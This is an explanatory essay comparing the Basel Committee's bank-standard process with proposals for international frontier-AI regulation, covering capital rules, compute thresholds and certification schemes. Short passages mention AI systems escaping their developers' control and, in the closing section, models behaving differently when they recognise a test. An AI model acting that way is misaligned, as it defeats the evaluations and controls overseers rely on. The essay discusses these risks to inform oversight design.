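# The Basel Committee as a model for international AI standard-setting

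## How the Basel Committee's non-binding rules become national law

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that sets international standards for banks. Its standards have no legal force until a country adopts them, but its members have been writing them into national law since the late 1980s, and so have many countries with no seat on the Committee. People who work on the governance of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) are interested in this record because it bears on whether countries can align their AI rules without a treaty. Countries are starting to regulate these systems separately, and a treaty may take years to negotiate, if governments agree on one at all.

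In a January 2024 interview, Pablo Hernández de Cos, then the Committee's chair, said that the world was less likely to get AI right without a coordinated response, and that other fields could "to a certain extent leverage from this experience" of financial regulators (Prakash, 2024, *AI’s impact and lack of coordinated regulation ‘could change the course of history’*). His reported remarks commend cooperation but do not include a design for an AI body. Tech Policy Press' *How a small Swiss city could help regulators avoid the next Grok*, a commentary on digital regulation, is more specific. It argues that regulators will probably never agree on which content or behaviour a company's risk assessment should cover, but could agree on when companies must carry one out and how to judge the result.

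Basel standards are as detailed as legislation, and countries promise to apply them, but no court can make a country keep that promise. They therefore don't fit neatly into any of the three tiers that ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, envisages for AI: a binding regime for extreme risks, voluntary technical cooperation on things like evaluation methods and incident reports, and national discretion over everything else.

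### The Committee today

Forty-five institutions from 28 jurisdictions belong to the Committee. The membership list in the Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* includes Hong Kong and the European Union as well as countries. The United States has four seats: the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and two other federal bank regulators. China has two, for its central bank and its financial regulator. Russia's central bank is still listed but cannot attend because the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has suspended its access. The legal scholar Ortino points out in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* that the delegates come from technical authorities, not ministries.

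The BIS, a Basel institution owned by central banks, provides the secretariat, whose staff are mostly on loan from member institutions. The Committee usually meets three times a year. Under the Committee's *Charter*, each member sends a senior official with the authority to commit the institution, such as a deputy governor or a head of banking supervision. The Committee decides by consensus, so a group of large countries cannot outvote a small one.

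The Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision oversees the Committee, appoints its chair, sets the general direction of its work and endorses major decisions. The Group's members run the institutions that send delegates to the Committee, so those endorsing a standard include the heads of many of the authorities that will later have to implement it at home.

Under the Basel Committee's Charter, its decisions "do not have legal force", and the Charter itself is not a treaty. Ortino notes that the Committee also lacks legal personality, meaning it does not exist in law as a body separate from its members. It relies on its members' commitments to apply the standards at home by an agreed date, submit to reviews by other members, and promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests".

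### From a draft to a bank's books

The Basel Committee's first capital accord, a package of bank standards that the Committee agreed on, illustrates the whole process from non-binding rule to national law. The accord, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now usually called Basel I, set a minimum capital ratio, which is a bank's own loss-absorbing funds divided by its risk-adjusted assets.

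Specialists begin the work on a standard. The Committee spent several years on the 1988 text before publishing anything. Today a standing Policy and Standards Group leads this stage, and working groups of experts from the member institutions support its technical work.

The next step is public consultation. The Committee published its proposals in December 1987. Each country in the Group of Ten (G10), the industrial countries whose central banks had founded the Committee, ran a consultation at home, and supervisors elsewhere received copies. The replies helped decide which foreign borrowers a bank could treat as safe. The Committee had proposed either treating domestic and foreign claims differently or naming a group of creditworthy countries. Banks overwhelmingly preferred the named group, arguing, among other things, that a domestic-foreign distinction would discourage them from holding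 the bonds of major foreign governments as a liquid reserve. The Committee chose a group made up mainly of members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

The Committee must now consult on every standard, normally for 90 days, or 45 for technical amendments, and it usually publishes the comments. This cycle of consultation and revision is nearly continuous. In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) issued final amendments on "window dressing", in which the largest banks briefly shrink their balance sheets around reporting dates to look less important to the financial system. On the same day it opened a consultation on the method for identifying those banks.

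After consultation, the members have to agree. All of them accepted the 1988 text, but the Committee had to accommodate disagreements. When one country maintained that only the most solid kind of capital should count, the Committee recorded the objection in a footnote and went ahead. Supervisors also disagreed about how to measure the risk on swaps and similar contracts, so the Committee let each country choose between two methods. The G10 central bank governors then endorsed the accord, and the Committee released it in July 1988. The Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision now has the endorsing role.

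At that point no bank had a new legal duty. The accord left each country to decide how to introduce the rules under its own legal system. In some countries the supervisor could change the capital rules fairly quickly after a consultation. Others might need legislation, and members of the European Community also had to fit the accord to a common rule that the Community was preparing. The Basel Committee still leaves implementation to its members. It expects each member to put a standard through its own rule-making process by a set date, and to seek the closest possible equivalent where it cannot copy the text. A dashboard on the BIS website records when each member published its domestic rules and when they took effect.

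The last step, supervision, is also national. A bank answers to the authority that licenses it, under that country's rules. The Committee does not license banks and cannot fine them. Under the 1988 timetable, national supervisors were to hold international banks to a ratio of 7.25% by the end of 1990 and 8% by the end of 1992. In September 1993 the Committee, which was judging its own members, announced that G10 banks with material international business were meeting the minimum, according to its official history.

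### What kind of rule this is

Basel standards are non-binding rules, which states agree to apply but have no legal duty to apply. A state that ratifies a treaty, by contrast, is bound by international law to carry it out, and the other parties can hold it responsible for a breach, sometimes before a tribunal. International trade and investment rest mainly on binding law of this kind. A country that departs from a Basel standard faces no legal consequences, as Ortino observes, which makes it easier for domestic interests to prevail when the national rule is written.

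Basel standards also differ from voluntary industry standards, such as those published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which companies can choose to adopt. A firm might follow ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI systems, because a customer asks for it or because the certificate helps with sales, and no government has to do anything. Under Basel, regulators make the commitment. It is voluntary for states, but once a regulator has turned a standard into a domestic rule, the banks it covers must comply.

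Basel standards are also minimum standards, which a country may exceed but which other countries expect it to meet. In *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*, Hernández de Cos (2026), by then head of the BIS, called this "common minimum global baseline" perhaps one of the framework's strengths. He said that countries can and should go further where their banks carry more risk, and that cooperation does not require full harmonisation.

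The Committee's minimum standards are written only for "internationally active banks". *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* (Hohl, Sison and colleagues, 2018) explains that the Committee has deliberately never defined the term. Each country decides which of its banks count, and many apply the rules to purely domestic banks as well.

### A worked example from Basel I

Capital, at its simplest, is what a bank owns minus what it owes. When a borrower fails to repay, the loss falls on the bank's shareholders before it reaches depositors. Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025), in *Bank regulation and supervision*, a lecture by members of the Committee's secretariat, describe capital as funding that protects a bank's other funders by bearing losses ahead of them. How much of it a bank needs depends on how risky its assets are, so the 1988 accord attached a percentage, or risk weight, to each broad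 class of asset. The sum of the weighted amounts is the bank's risk-weighted assets. The rule is then:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Suppose a bank lends 100 to a company, 100 in home mortgages and 100 to the government of a rich country.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan to a company | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Loan to an OECD government | 100 | 0% | 0 |
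| Total | 300 | | 150 |

The bank needs capital equal to 8% of 150, which is 12. At least half of that must be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves. Depositors and other lenders can supply the remaining 288 of its funding.

If the company cannot repay 10 of its loan, the bank writes off that amount. Its capital falls from 12 to 2, and its risk-weighted assets fall to 140. Depositors have lost nothing, but the ratio has dropped to about 1.4%, so the supervisor can see at once that the bank must raise more capital or cut back its riskier lending.

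A second bank of the same size, with all 300 in company loans, would need capital of 24. The two banks have the same total assets, but the risk-weighted ratio takes into account their different holdings and makes them comparable. A supervisor in Tokyo can also use it to compare a Japanese bank with a German one, and the Committee preferred a risk-weighted ratio partly because it gave a fairer basis for comparing banking systems with different structures. A common ratio also helps supervisors assess a single banking group. Esho and colleagues recount that in the 1970s countries differed widely in how much capital they required and what they counted as capital, so a supervisor assessing a bank with foreign subsidiaries had to add up figures that did not match. A shared minimum also narrows the advantage that a bank could gain from a lenient home regulator.

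Banks' capital ratios are comparable across countries only to the extent that those countries use the same risk weights. Some countries planned to use their discretion to give government securities a weight of 10% instead of zero. In those countries, if the bank in the example held its government lending as securities, the same bank would have risk-weighted assets of 160 and a requirement of 12.8. The Committee expected such differences to be negligible overall. It was more worried about what the ratio left out, and warned that capital ratios "judged in isolation" could mislead, because a bank's strength also depends on the quality of its assets and on what it has already set aside for bad loans.

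### Three accords and their spread

Basel I (1988) introduced the 8% minimum. It initially covered the risk that borrowers default, and the Committee added market risk in 1996. Basel II (2004) added a capital requirement for operational risk, a supervisory review of each bank and disclosure requirements. It also greatly expanded banks' use of their own methods of calculating risk, known as internal models. The Committee issued Basel III in stages from 2010 to 2017 in response to the financial crisis. Basel III required more and better capital, introduced liquidity rules, limited the benefit banks could get from internal models, and set a leverage ratio that does not use risk weights.

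The leverage ratio closes a gap that the worked example leaves open. Under Basel I, a bank with 300 in zero-weighted government loans needed no capital against them, but a 3% leverage minimum requires it to hold 9 in capital. Additions like this have lengthened the rulebook from 28 pages in 1988 to, by Hernández de Cos's count, around 1,850 now.

Accounts of the Committee commonly report that more than 100 jurisdictions use its accords, although only 28 have a seat. BIS research by Hohl and colleagues supports this figure. They surveyed 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee in May 2018 and found that all had adopted some version of the risk-based capital rules, so the total including members is well above 100. But the rules these jurisdictions had adopted varied widely. Sixty had key elements of Basel III, ten had Basel II, and thirty still had Basel I, which was by then thirty years old.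 Ninety-seven had modified the capital rules to suit their own banks, and only sixteen had adopted the Basel leverage ratio.

The non-member countries that adopted the Committee's rules had made no commitment to it and had no part in its decisions, though they could comment and some sit on a consultative group. Hohl and colleagues suggest that these countries adopted the rules anyway because the earlier accords were simple enough to apply to almost any bank, and because adopting them gave a country's regulation some international recognition.

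## What AI proposals take from Basel and from other bodies

Some people who cite bank regulation as a model for AI want to copy the institution, a committee of regulators who agree on non-binding rules and then enact them in their own countries. Others want to copy the content of bank rules, such as safety buffers that grow with risk. Still others cite finance only as evidence that governments can cooperate on a difficult technical subject. Two much-cited 2023 designs for an international AI body draw mainly on the organisations that deal with aviation, shipping, money laundering and nuclear material instead.

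### Finance as an example of cooperation

In January 2024, Hernández de Cos suggested that other fields might learn from financial regulators and said, as Prakash reported, that nobody could solve the challenges of AI or climate without a common international agreement. Verdict, a trade publication, summarised this as a call to use financial regulation as "a key blueprint" for AI. He offered less than a blueprint, which would have to settle who sits on the new body, what it may decide and how its decisions reach AI developers. His speech *Managing AI in banking* (Hernández de Cos, 2024) covers a separate subject, the Committee's own work on banks' use of AI.

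*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over the pace of frontier AI, takes a good deal from banking but little from Basel. Its model is the national bank supervisor, who works inside the bank and has powers ranging from a warning letter to the withdrawal of a licence. Because no comparable law covers AI developers, the paper proposes starting with a contract. It cites the New York clearing house, an association of banks that inspected members rumoured to be in trouble, published the results, and could suspend or expel those that did not pass. Statutory supervision later replaced this arrangement. The paper mentions the Basel Committee only as the body that now sets common standards for national supervisors. Supervision within countries therefore came before coordination between them, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the Committee.

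### A committee of AI regulators

In the case study *Scaling and Sustaining Standards*, C.K. (2023) looked for lessons in the Basel accords for people who want international standards for AI and biosecurity. The study appeared on 16 July 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who work on AI risk publish. It draws on about six weeks of research, including interviews.

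C.K. attributes the accords' success to several features that an AI committee could copy. The Committee began with a small group of countries that held most of the world's banking capital. It started with a simple standard and revised it repeatedly, and a permanent secretariat kept a messy process moving. Other causes are harder to reproduce. Bank failures had already convinced governments that they had a shared problem, and the United States pressed for common capital rules.

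C.K. advises against prioritising Basel-like AI standards in the near term without much more work to build consensus about the risks, and expects such an effort to go worse than Basel did unless there are first many warnings from AI short of catastrophe. Consensus also does little about malicious users, who have no counterpart in the financial risks that the accords address. Because agreement takes years, C.K. warns against relying on standards to delay AI development, but does favour voluntary standards straight away, mainly to assemble the people, agenda and infrastructure that later standards would need. C.K. labels these views speculative. They also predate the AI safety institutes, the government testing bodies that would be obvious candidates for seats on an AI committee.

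*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give an international network of AI safety institutes far more power than the Basel Committee has. The treaty would set a threshold of computing power above which a developer must undergo audits of its models, security and management. The network would oversee the audits and could pause a project if it judged the risks unacceptable. Like the Basel Committee, it would bring together national technical bodies, but the treaty would bind states, unlike a Basel accord.

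Scholefield and colleagues also reviewed earlier proposals and refer readers to a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos for a fuller survey of suggested institutions. Proposals for international agreements set the threshold for regulation between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a ten-thousandfold range. A committee that wanted an AI equivalent of Basel's 8% would first have to narrow that range.

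Some proposals for an international AI body favour broad membership over a small group. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report whose contributors come mostly from Chinese institutions and companies, gives the United Nations the central role. That would give countries without large AI industries a say, whereas the G10 countries wrote Basel I and others could only comment.

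### Bank rules rewritten for AI developers

Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows mainly the content of bank rules. Macro-prudential regulation deals with risks that build up across a whole financial system, while ordinary supervision covers one bank at a time. Mehta argues that current AI safety practice resembles ordinary supervision, because developers and evaluators test models and decide on releases one at a time. A technique for getting around one developer's safeguards might work on similar systems elsewhere before any single company could respond through its own review.

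The proposal covers the AI systems that developers use internally, which are often more capable than their public products and subject to less regulation. It translates six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Purpose in banking | Mehta's AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | Riskier banks hold more capital | Riskier systems get more testing, audits and restrictions |
| Tier for systemically important banks | Stricter rules where one failure could spread | Stricter rules for developers whose failure could affect the whole sector |
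| Countercyclical buffer | Extra capital during credit booms | Tighter controls when capabilities surge |
| Public disclosure | Outsiders can compare banks | Developers publish computing use, safety results and incident counts |
| Living wills | Plans for winding up a failing bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
| Expertise at central banks | Regulators can check what banks report | A government unit with machine-learning specialists |

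Mehta lists all six under Basel III, though the last two belong to post-crisis financial regulation more broadly.

A bank's capital requirement depends on its risk-weighted assets, so Mehta needs an equivalent measure for AI. The proposed one is called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each rated from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the sector. A model with an effective compute of 100, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 has a score of 10. If the developer then connects it to more internal systems and its reach rises to 0.6, its score rises to 30 without any further training.

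A higher score requires a larger "buffer", which here means operational controls, not money. The developer might have to isolate the model from networks, restrict its tools, deploy it more slowly or commission more independent audits. The buffer also depends on two other measures. The first is the number of hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by a fully independent tester count as 1,000 if the tester can examine the model's internals, but as 200 if the tester can only send it prompts. The second is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

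#### The countercyclical buffer

In banking, this buffer is extra capital that national authorities require when lending grows unusually fast. Their common reference point is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between an economy's ratio of credit to output and the long-run trend of that ratio. The bank in the earlier worked example had risk-weighted assets of 150 and needed capital of 12. If its regulator set a countercyclical buffer of 2%, the bank would need another 3. In a downturn, the regulator could remove the buffer requirement, and the bank could use the 3 to absorb losses and keep lending.

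Mehta replaces the credit-to-GDP gap with a Capability Surge Index. A government coordinator would add up the Compute-at-Risk of frontier models at the most important developers and calculate how fast the total had risen over a recent period of a few weeks to a few quarters. The index would also include two faster signals: whether any model had crossed a pre-announced danger threshold, and how steeply scores were rising on standard tests of AI agents.

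The coordinator would set the buffer, using the index as a guide. If the index rose from 200 to 300 in a quarter, the coordinator would have to respond in public, either by tightening controls or by explaining why it had left them alone. Mehta takes this "guided discretion" from the banking version, because a rapid rise in the index, like one in credit, isn't always dangerous. When progress slowed, the coordinator would relax the controls. Mehta expects these adjustments to dampen races between developers, and thinks a regime that visibly loosens in calm periods is more likely to survive changes of government. A moving requirement is also harder to game than a fixed threshold, which a developer can stay just below.

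The index could miss a simultaneous rise in autonomy across the sector, which is the kind of change a macro-prudential tool is supposed to detect. Autonomy is a relative score, so the most autonomous system always gets a 1. If every developer doubled the autonomy of its systems in the same month, none of the autonomy scores would change, and the total would rise only if training compute rose too. The tests of AI agents might reveal the change, so a lot would depend on how much weight the coordinator gave them.

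The analogy also fails when something goes wrong, because a bank can use its buffer to cover losses, but a developer can't use last year's audits to contain a model that has escaped its control. Mehta acknowledges that AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can inject money into the financial system in a crisis, and concludes that this makes preventive measures more important. AI capabilities also don't appear on a balance sheet that an auditor could check.

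Mehta considers gaming the most structurally important failure, since developers would have reason to improve their scores without reducing the underlying risk. Banks have done this by choosing favourable assumptions in their internal models. Basel III responded with a floor, under which risk-weighted assets calculated with internal models cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. Mehta's equivalent is a standard table for scoring autonomy and reach. Developers would publish both their own score and the one from the table. The proposed system does not exist yet, and Mehta suggests testing it through exercises and a voluntary pilot.

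The proposal also draws on the Committee as an institution. Each country would have a coordinator, and the coordinators would share baseline standards, a reporting format and a public "AI-Basel dashboard" of national progress. Mehta thinks even an agreement among the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would do much to stop developers from choosing jurisdictions for their lenient rules.

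### Models from aviation, money laundering and nuclear safeguards

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions, of which the Advanced AI Governance Organization comes closest to a regulator. It would set international safety standards and help countries implement them. It might also monitor compliance if states had an incentive to undercut one another. The paper's precedents for it include FATF, ICAO and the IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear facilities, but not the Basel Committee.

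These bodies differ in what they examine and in what happens to a country that falls short:

| Body | What it examines | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Whether members' bank rules match its standards | Publication of the finding, with no legal penalty |
| FATF | Whether a country has controls on money laundering and whether they work | A place on a public "grey" or "black" list |
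| ICAO | How well a state oversees aviation safety | Other states may bar that country's airlines |
| IAEA | Whether states keep their nuclear safeguards commitments | Referral to the UN Security Council |

Ho and colleagues set out a range of monitoring options. The mildest is self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. FATF and ICAO go further by assessing how countries regulate, and the most intrusive option, partly modelled on the IAEA, would send inspectors to large data centres. States may be less willing to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

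Ho and colleagues leave open whether the organisation would work. International standard-setting is slow, and a frontier model may be outdated and widely available a year later. They suggest that small groups of leading states might have to deal with urgent risks first, though countries left out at the start may be harder to recruit later. States might take part out of self-interest, since many that are not full FATF members adopt its standards anyway. Basel's standards have spread beyond the committee's members in a similar way. Otherwise, states could offer AI technology or computing power to countries that join, or restrict imports from those that stay out.

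In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) set out a full design for an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not firms or individual AI projects. They say the design borrows from ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which audits how states regulate shipping.

The organisation would first set minimum standards for national regulation. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, a country would have to license frontier models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would then check whether the country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would still deal directly with developers, partly because international inspectors might carry technical secrets from one country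 to another. Small states without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them.

Certification would matter because market access would depend on it. Certified countries would refuse imports of products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to that country. Each country would put both restrictions in its domestic law, so the organisation would need no enforcement powers. Trager and colleagues argue that international trade law probably allows such restrictions on safety or security grounds, as long as they are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism.

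The proposal also has an optional stronger version, in which a country must enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. This addresses a common problem with sanctions, which is that every country would like others to bear the cost of imposing them. The restrictions apply by default, and a government that wants to keep trading with an uncertified country must either persuade the others to change the rules or lose its own access.

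As evidence that such regimes can work, Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. They also report that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the regime. Aircraft improved greatly over those 75 years, and Trager and colleagues note that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. The research they cite on international treaties is more relevant. It found that agreements with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

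### When a country declines to adopt a standard

Suppose thirty countries negotiate a standard requiring developers to test every frontier model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. One of them, Norland, is home to a large AI developer. Norland's delegate accepts the text, but the government declines to adopt it.

Under a Basel-type committee, the deadline passes and Norland's entry on a public dashboard stays blank. A peer assessment reports that its rules fall short. No legal penalty follows, and Norland's developer can go on selling untested models abroad unless individual countries decide to stop it. (If Norland's delegate had objected earlier, there might have been no standard at all, because the committee decides by consensus.)

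Norland would still be under some pressure to adopt the standard. University of Oxford research on banking found that politicians may adopt Basel standards to attract foreign investors, while regulators treat them as best practice and banks want the reputation they need to expand abroad. Norland's developer might also want foreign hospitals and banks to trust its models. This approach requires little of governments, so they can agree on it sooner, and Norland stays in the talks and may adopt the standard later. But Norland, whose refusal matters most, would lose almost nothing by refusing. Developers in the other countries would soon complain about the cost of testing, and their governments might weaken the rules at home.

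A FATF-type body would send assessors to examine both Norland's laws and what its regulator did, which would make it harder for Norland to pass a law and then ignore it. The body would then put Norland on a public list of deficient countries. Foreign governments might exclude Norland's models from public contracts, and insurers might charge more to cover companies that use them. The body could also list a country that had never joined, which a committee relying on its members' promises cannot do.

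But a list works only if others act on it. A bank that deals with a country on a money-laundering list must answer to its own regulator, whereas a company that buys a Norland model may care only that it is the best or the cheapest. Unless governments gave buyers a reason to avoid listed countries, Norland could tolerate the embarrassment. The other members might also hesitate to list a powerful ally.

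Under the stronger version of Trager and colleagues' scheme, Norland would lose its certificate. The other 29 countries would have to block its AI products and goods from elsewhere with Norland's AI in their supply chains. They would also stop selling it advanced chips. None of the 29 would have to volunteer to punish Norland. Norland's developer would stand to lose most of its foreign customers, so it would have a strong reason to lobby its government to adopt the standard.

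The 29 would suffer too, because their companies would lose access to Norland's models. Customs officers also can't inspect software as they inspect a shipment of chips, and Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to evolve to deal with this. How well the scheme worked would depend on Norland's importance. If it sold most of its AI abroad and bought its chips from the others, it would probably give in. If it were itself the largest market or the main supplier of chips, some of the 29 might prefer to give up their certificates and keep trading with Norland. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a key state could set off a cascade of such departures. The regime might then collapse, or survive only in its weaker form, in which each country decides for itself whether to restrict trade.

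## Whether the conditions behind Basel hold for frontier AI

Anyone who argues that AI regulators should copy the Basel Committee because it worked for banks needs five things to be true of frontier AI as well:

1. Harm crosses borders, and a country that regulates alone puts its own firms at a disadvantage.
2. National authorities have the power to apply what they agree.
3. There is an agreed measure of risk.
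4. A small group of countries covers most of the activity and can agree.
5. Countries that stay out lose business.

### Cross-border harm and the cost of regulating alone

Bankhaus Herstatt was a fairly small German bank that traded heavily in foreign currencies. In June 1974 the German authorities discovered that it had concealed losses of more than half the book value of its assets. They followed the normal procedure for an insolvent domestic bank and closed it at 4 p.m., the end of the German business day, when it was only mid-morning in New York. Banks that had sold Herstatt $620 million worth of other currencies were still waiting for their dollars, and Herstatt's New York bank froze Herstatt's accounts. Herring (2017), in *International Coordination of Financial Supervision*, recounts that trading between the dollar and the mark nearly stopped for several weeks. Nobody knew which banks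 had lost money, so lenders cut off the ones that looked weakest.

The G10 governors founded the Committee at the end of that year. Most of the supervisors who came to its first meeting had never met their foreign counterparts. Their first agreement, the 1975 Concordat, divided responsibility for a bank's foreign offices between its home supervisor and the host country's. The Committee did not agree on a capital requirement until thirteen years later, and the push for it came from a different crisis.

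In the early 1980s several Latin American governments could no longer service their debts. The nine largest US banks had loans to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil alone equal to 140% of their capital, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. Congress agreed to put $8.4 billion into the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtors, but demanded higher capital requirements for American banks in return. The banks replied that they were already losing business to foreign competitors, particularly Japanese ones, under looser rules. Congress therefore linked the higher requirements to an international agreement. The Committee remained deadlocked until Paul Volcker, chair of the Federal Reserve, met Robin Leigh-Pemberton, governor of the Bank of England. Their meeting led to a proposal for a joint US-British accord, which spurred the other members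 to settle.

Political scientists disagree about whether the accord solved a problem that governments shared. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, holds that it did. In his account, states had been loosening their rules to give their banks a cost advantage, and they overcame this through changes in the market, a common understanding of the risks, and American and British leadership. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the accord produced no joint gains. In their account, American politicians solved a domestic problem by shifting income from Japanese banks to American ones, and other countries agreed only after the United States used its financial market power to make the existing arrangement untenable.

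The bargaining in Congress fits Oatley and Nabors's account of American motives. Other countries may still have gained, since a country whose banks lost market share could benefit from fewer bank failures abroad. Herring considers competitive equality a secondary aim, behind the safety of the banking system. If Kapstein is right, better shared evidence of danger would make an AI standard more likely. On Oatley and Nabors's account, a standard would depend more on a powerful government that faces pressure at home to regulate its developers and wants foreign rivals to face the same burden.

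AI harms can cross borders. Trager and colleagues point out that people anywhere can use a model over the internet, that thieves can copy it like any other file, and that someone could release a pathogen far from where an AI system helped to design it. There is less evidence that a country loses market share by regulating AI alone. Banks lost market share when their countries raised capital requirements unilaterally, but for AI the loss is mostly a prediction. Governments still act on that prediction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the US federal government opposing state AI rules because it feared they would slow development.

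A large market might even gain influence by moving first. After the EU passed its data protection law, companies such as Apple and Microsoft adopted EU privacy policy to keep access to European customers, and Trager and colleagues report effects on company policies and government rules in at least 120 countries. But a small country lacks this influence, and even the EU can only set conditions for products that companies want to sell there. A developer could keep a dangerous model out of Europe and use it elsewhere, and Europeans would still be exposed to any cyberattack or epidemic it made possible.

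### The powers of national authorities

Every founding member of the Basel Committee already regulated bank capital, and supervisors could carry out many of the early agreements without changing the law. Herring adds that the subject was obscure enough for politicians to leave much of it to the experts.

AI safety institutes have the expertise to write standards but usually lack the authority to impose them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) argues that the institutes are well placed to help write standards because they employ technical staff, have a mandate to work internationally and can bring the national industry together. But an institute's delegate could agree to a testing standard and then have to ask a parliament to impose it. The European Union is better prepared because its AI Act places obligations on the most capable general-purpose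 models, and the European Commission's AI Office can enforce them.

The American position matters most, and in late 2026 it is hard to describe. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order created the scaffolding for a workable regime but should have made that regime mandatory. A week after the order, the Commerce Department acted as if the framework were mandatory, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the directive as a halt to the models' foreign use. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

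So the United States can stop a model but has not shown that it can commit to a rule. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rule-making. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner's open questions included which models it covered and whether it barred developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Such a ban could prevent the other members of an AI committee from testing the models that concern them most.

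Three proposals in Congress would provide a firmer basis. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
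| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The government would also need staff to apply the law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another proposed framework, warns that a testing requirement will bind only as far as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Courts may also limit the law's reach. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

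Bank supervisors had gaps in their powers too. Several countries prohibited sharing bank information across borders, and West Germany had to pass legislation before it could supervise a banking group as a whole, which delayed the Committee's agreement on that principle until 1979. The supervisors kept meeting in the meantime. AI officials could do the same, and some of their governments might legislate faster if they had an agreed text to work from. But West Germany already had a working system of bank supervision when it added this power, and most countries have no comparable system for AI developers.

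### A measure of risk

The founding members of the Basel Committee agreed that capital was a crucial protection against losses, but disagreed about how to define it. The two main candidates for a common measure in AI are the computing power used in training and tests of what a model can do.

A developer can estimate training compute in advance, and a regulator can check the estimate against the hardware. Trager and colleagues gave an illustrative threshold of 10²⁴ operations, which they expected regulators to adjust as algorithms improved. Governments have since chosen higher figures. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a Geneva security institute, reports that South Korean rules and a Chinese framework both use a reference point of about 10²⁶. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more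 than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. These government figures differ by a factor of about ten, compared with ten thousand for earlier proposals.

Even an agreed compute threshold can be a poor measure of danger. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and better algorithms make training ten times as efficient. A developer could then match last year's regulated models with 10²⁵ operations and escape the rules. Developers can also make a model more dangerous after training by modifying it or connecting it to new tools. Trager and colleagues cite a molecule-design system that acquired unexpectedly dangerous capabilities after small changes. Compute also doesn't measure safeguards, so a model that refuses to help with a weapon counts the same as one that helps, if both were trained with the same compute. In this respect, compute is closer to a bank's total assets than to its risk-weighted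 assets.

Capability evaluations measure the danger more directly. Testers might check whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen or break into a computer network. But a poor score shows only what the testers could get out of the model with the time and tools they had, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Results for biology and hacking also can't be combined into a single figure the way different kinds of loans can once each has a risk weight. Countries would also have to agree on a pass mark, which depends on how much risk they will accept. Fort therefore considers safety thresholds best suited to a group of like-minded countries. GCSP expects some governments to classify their evaluations, which would prevent the other members from checking the results.

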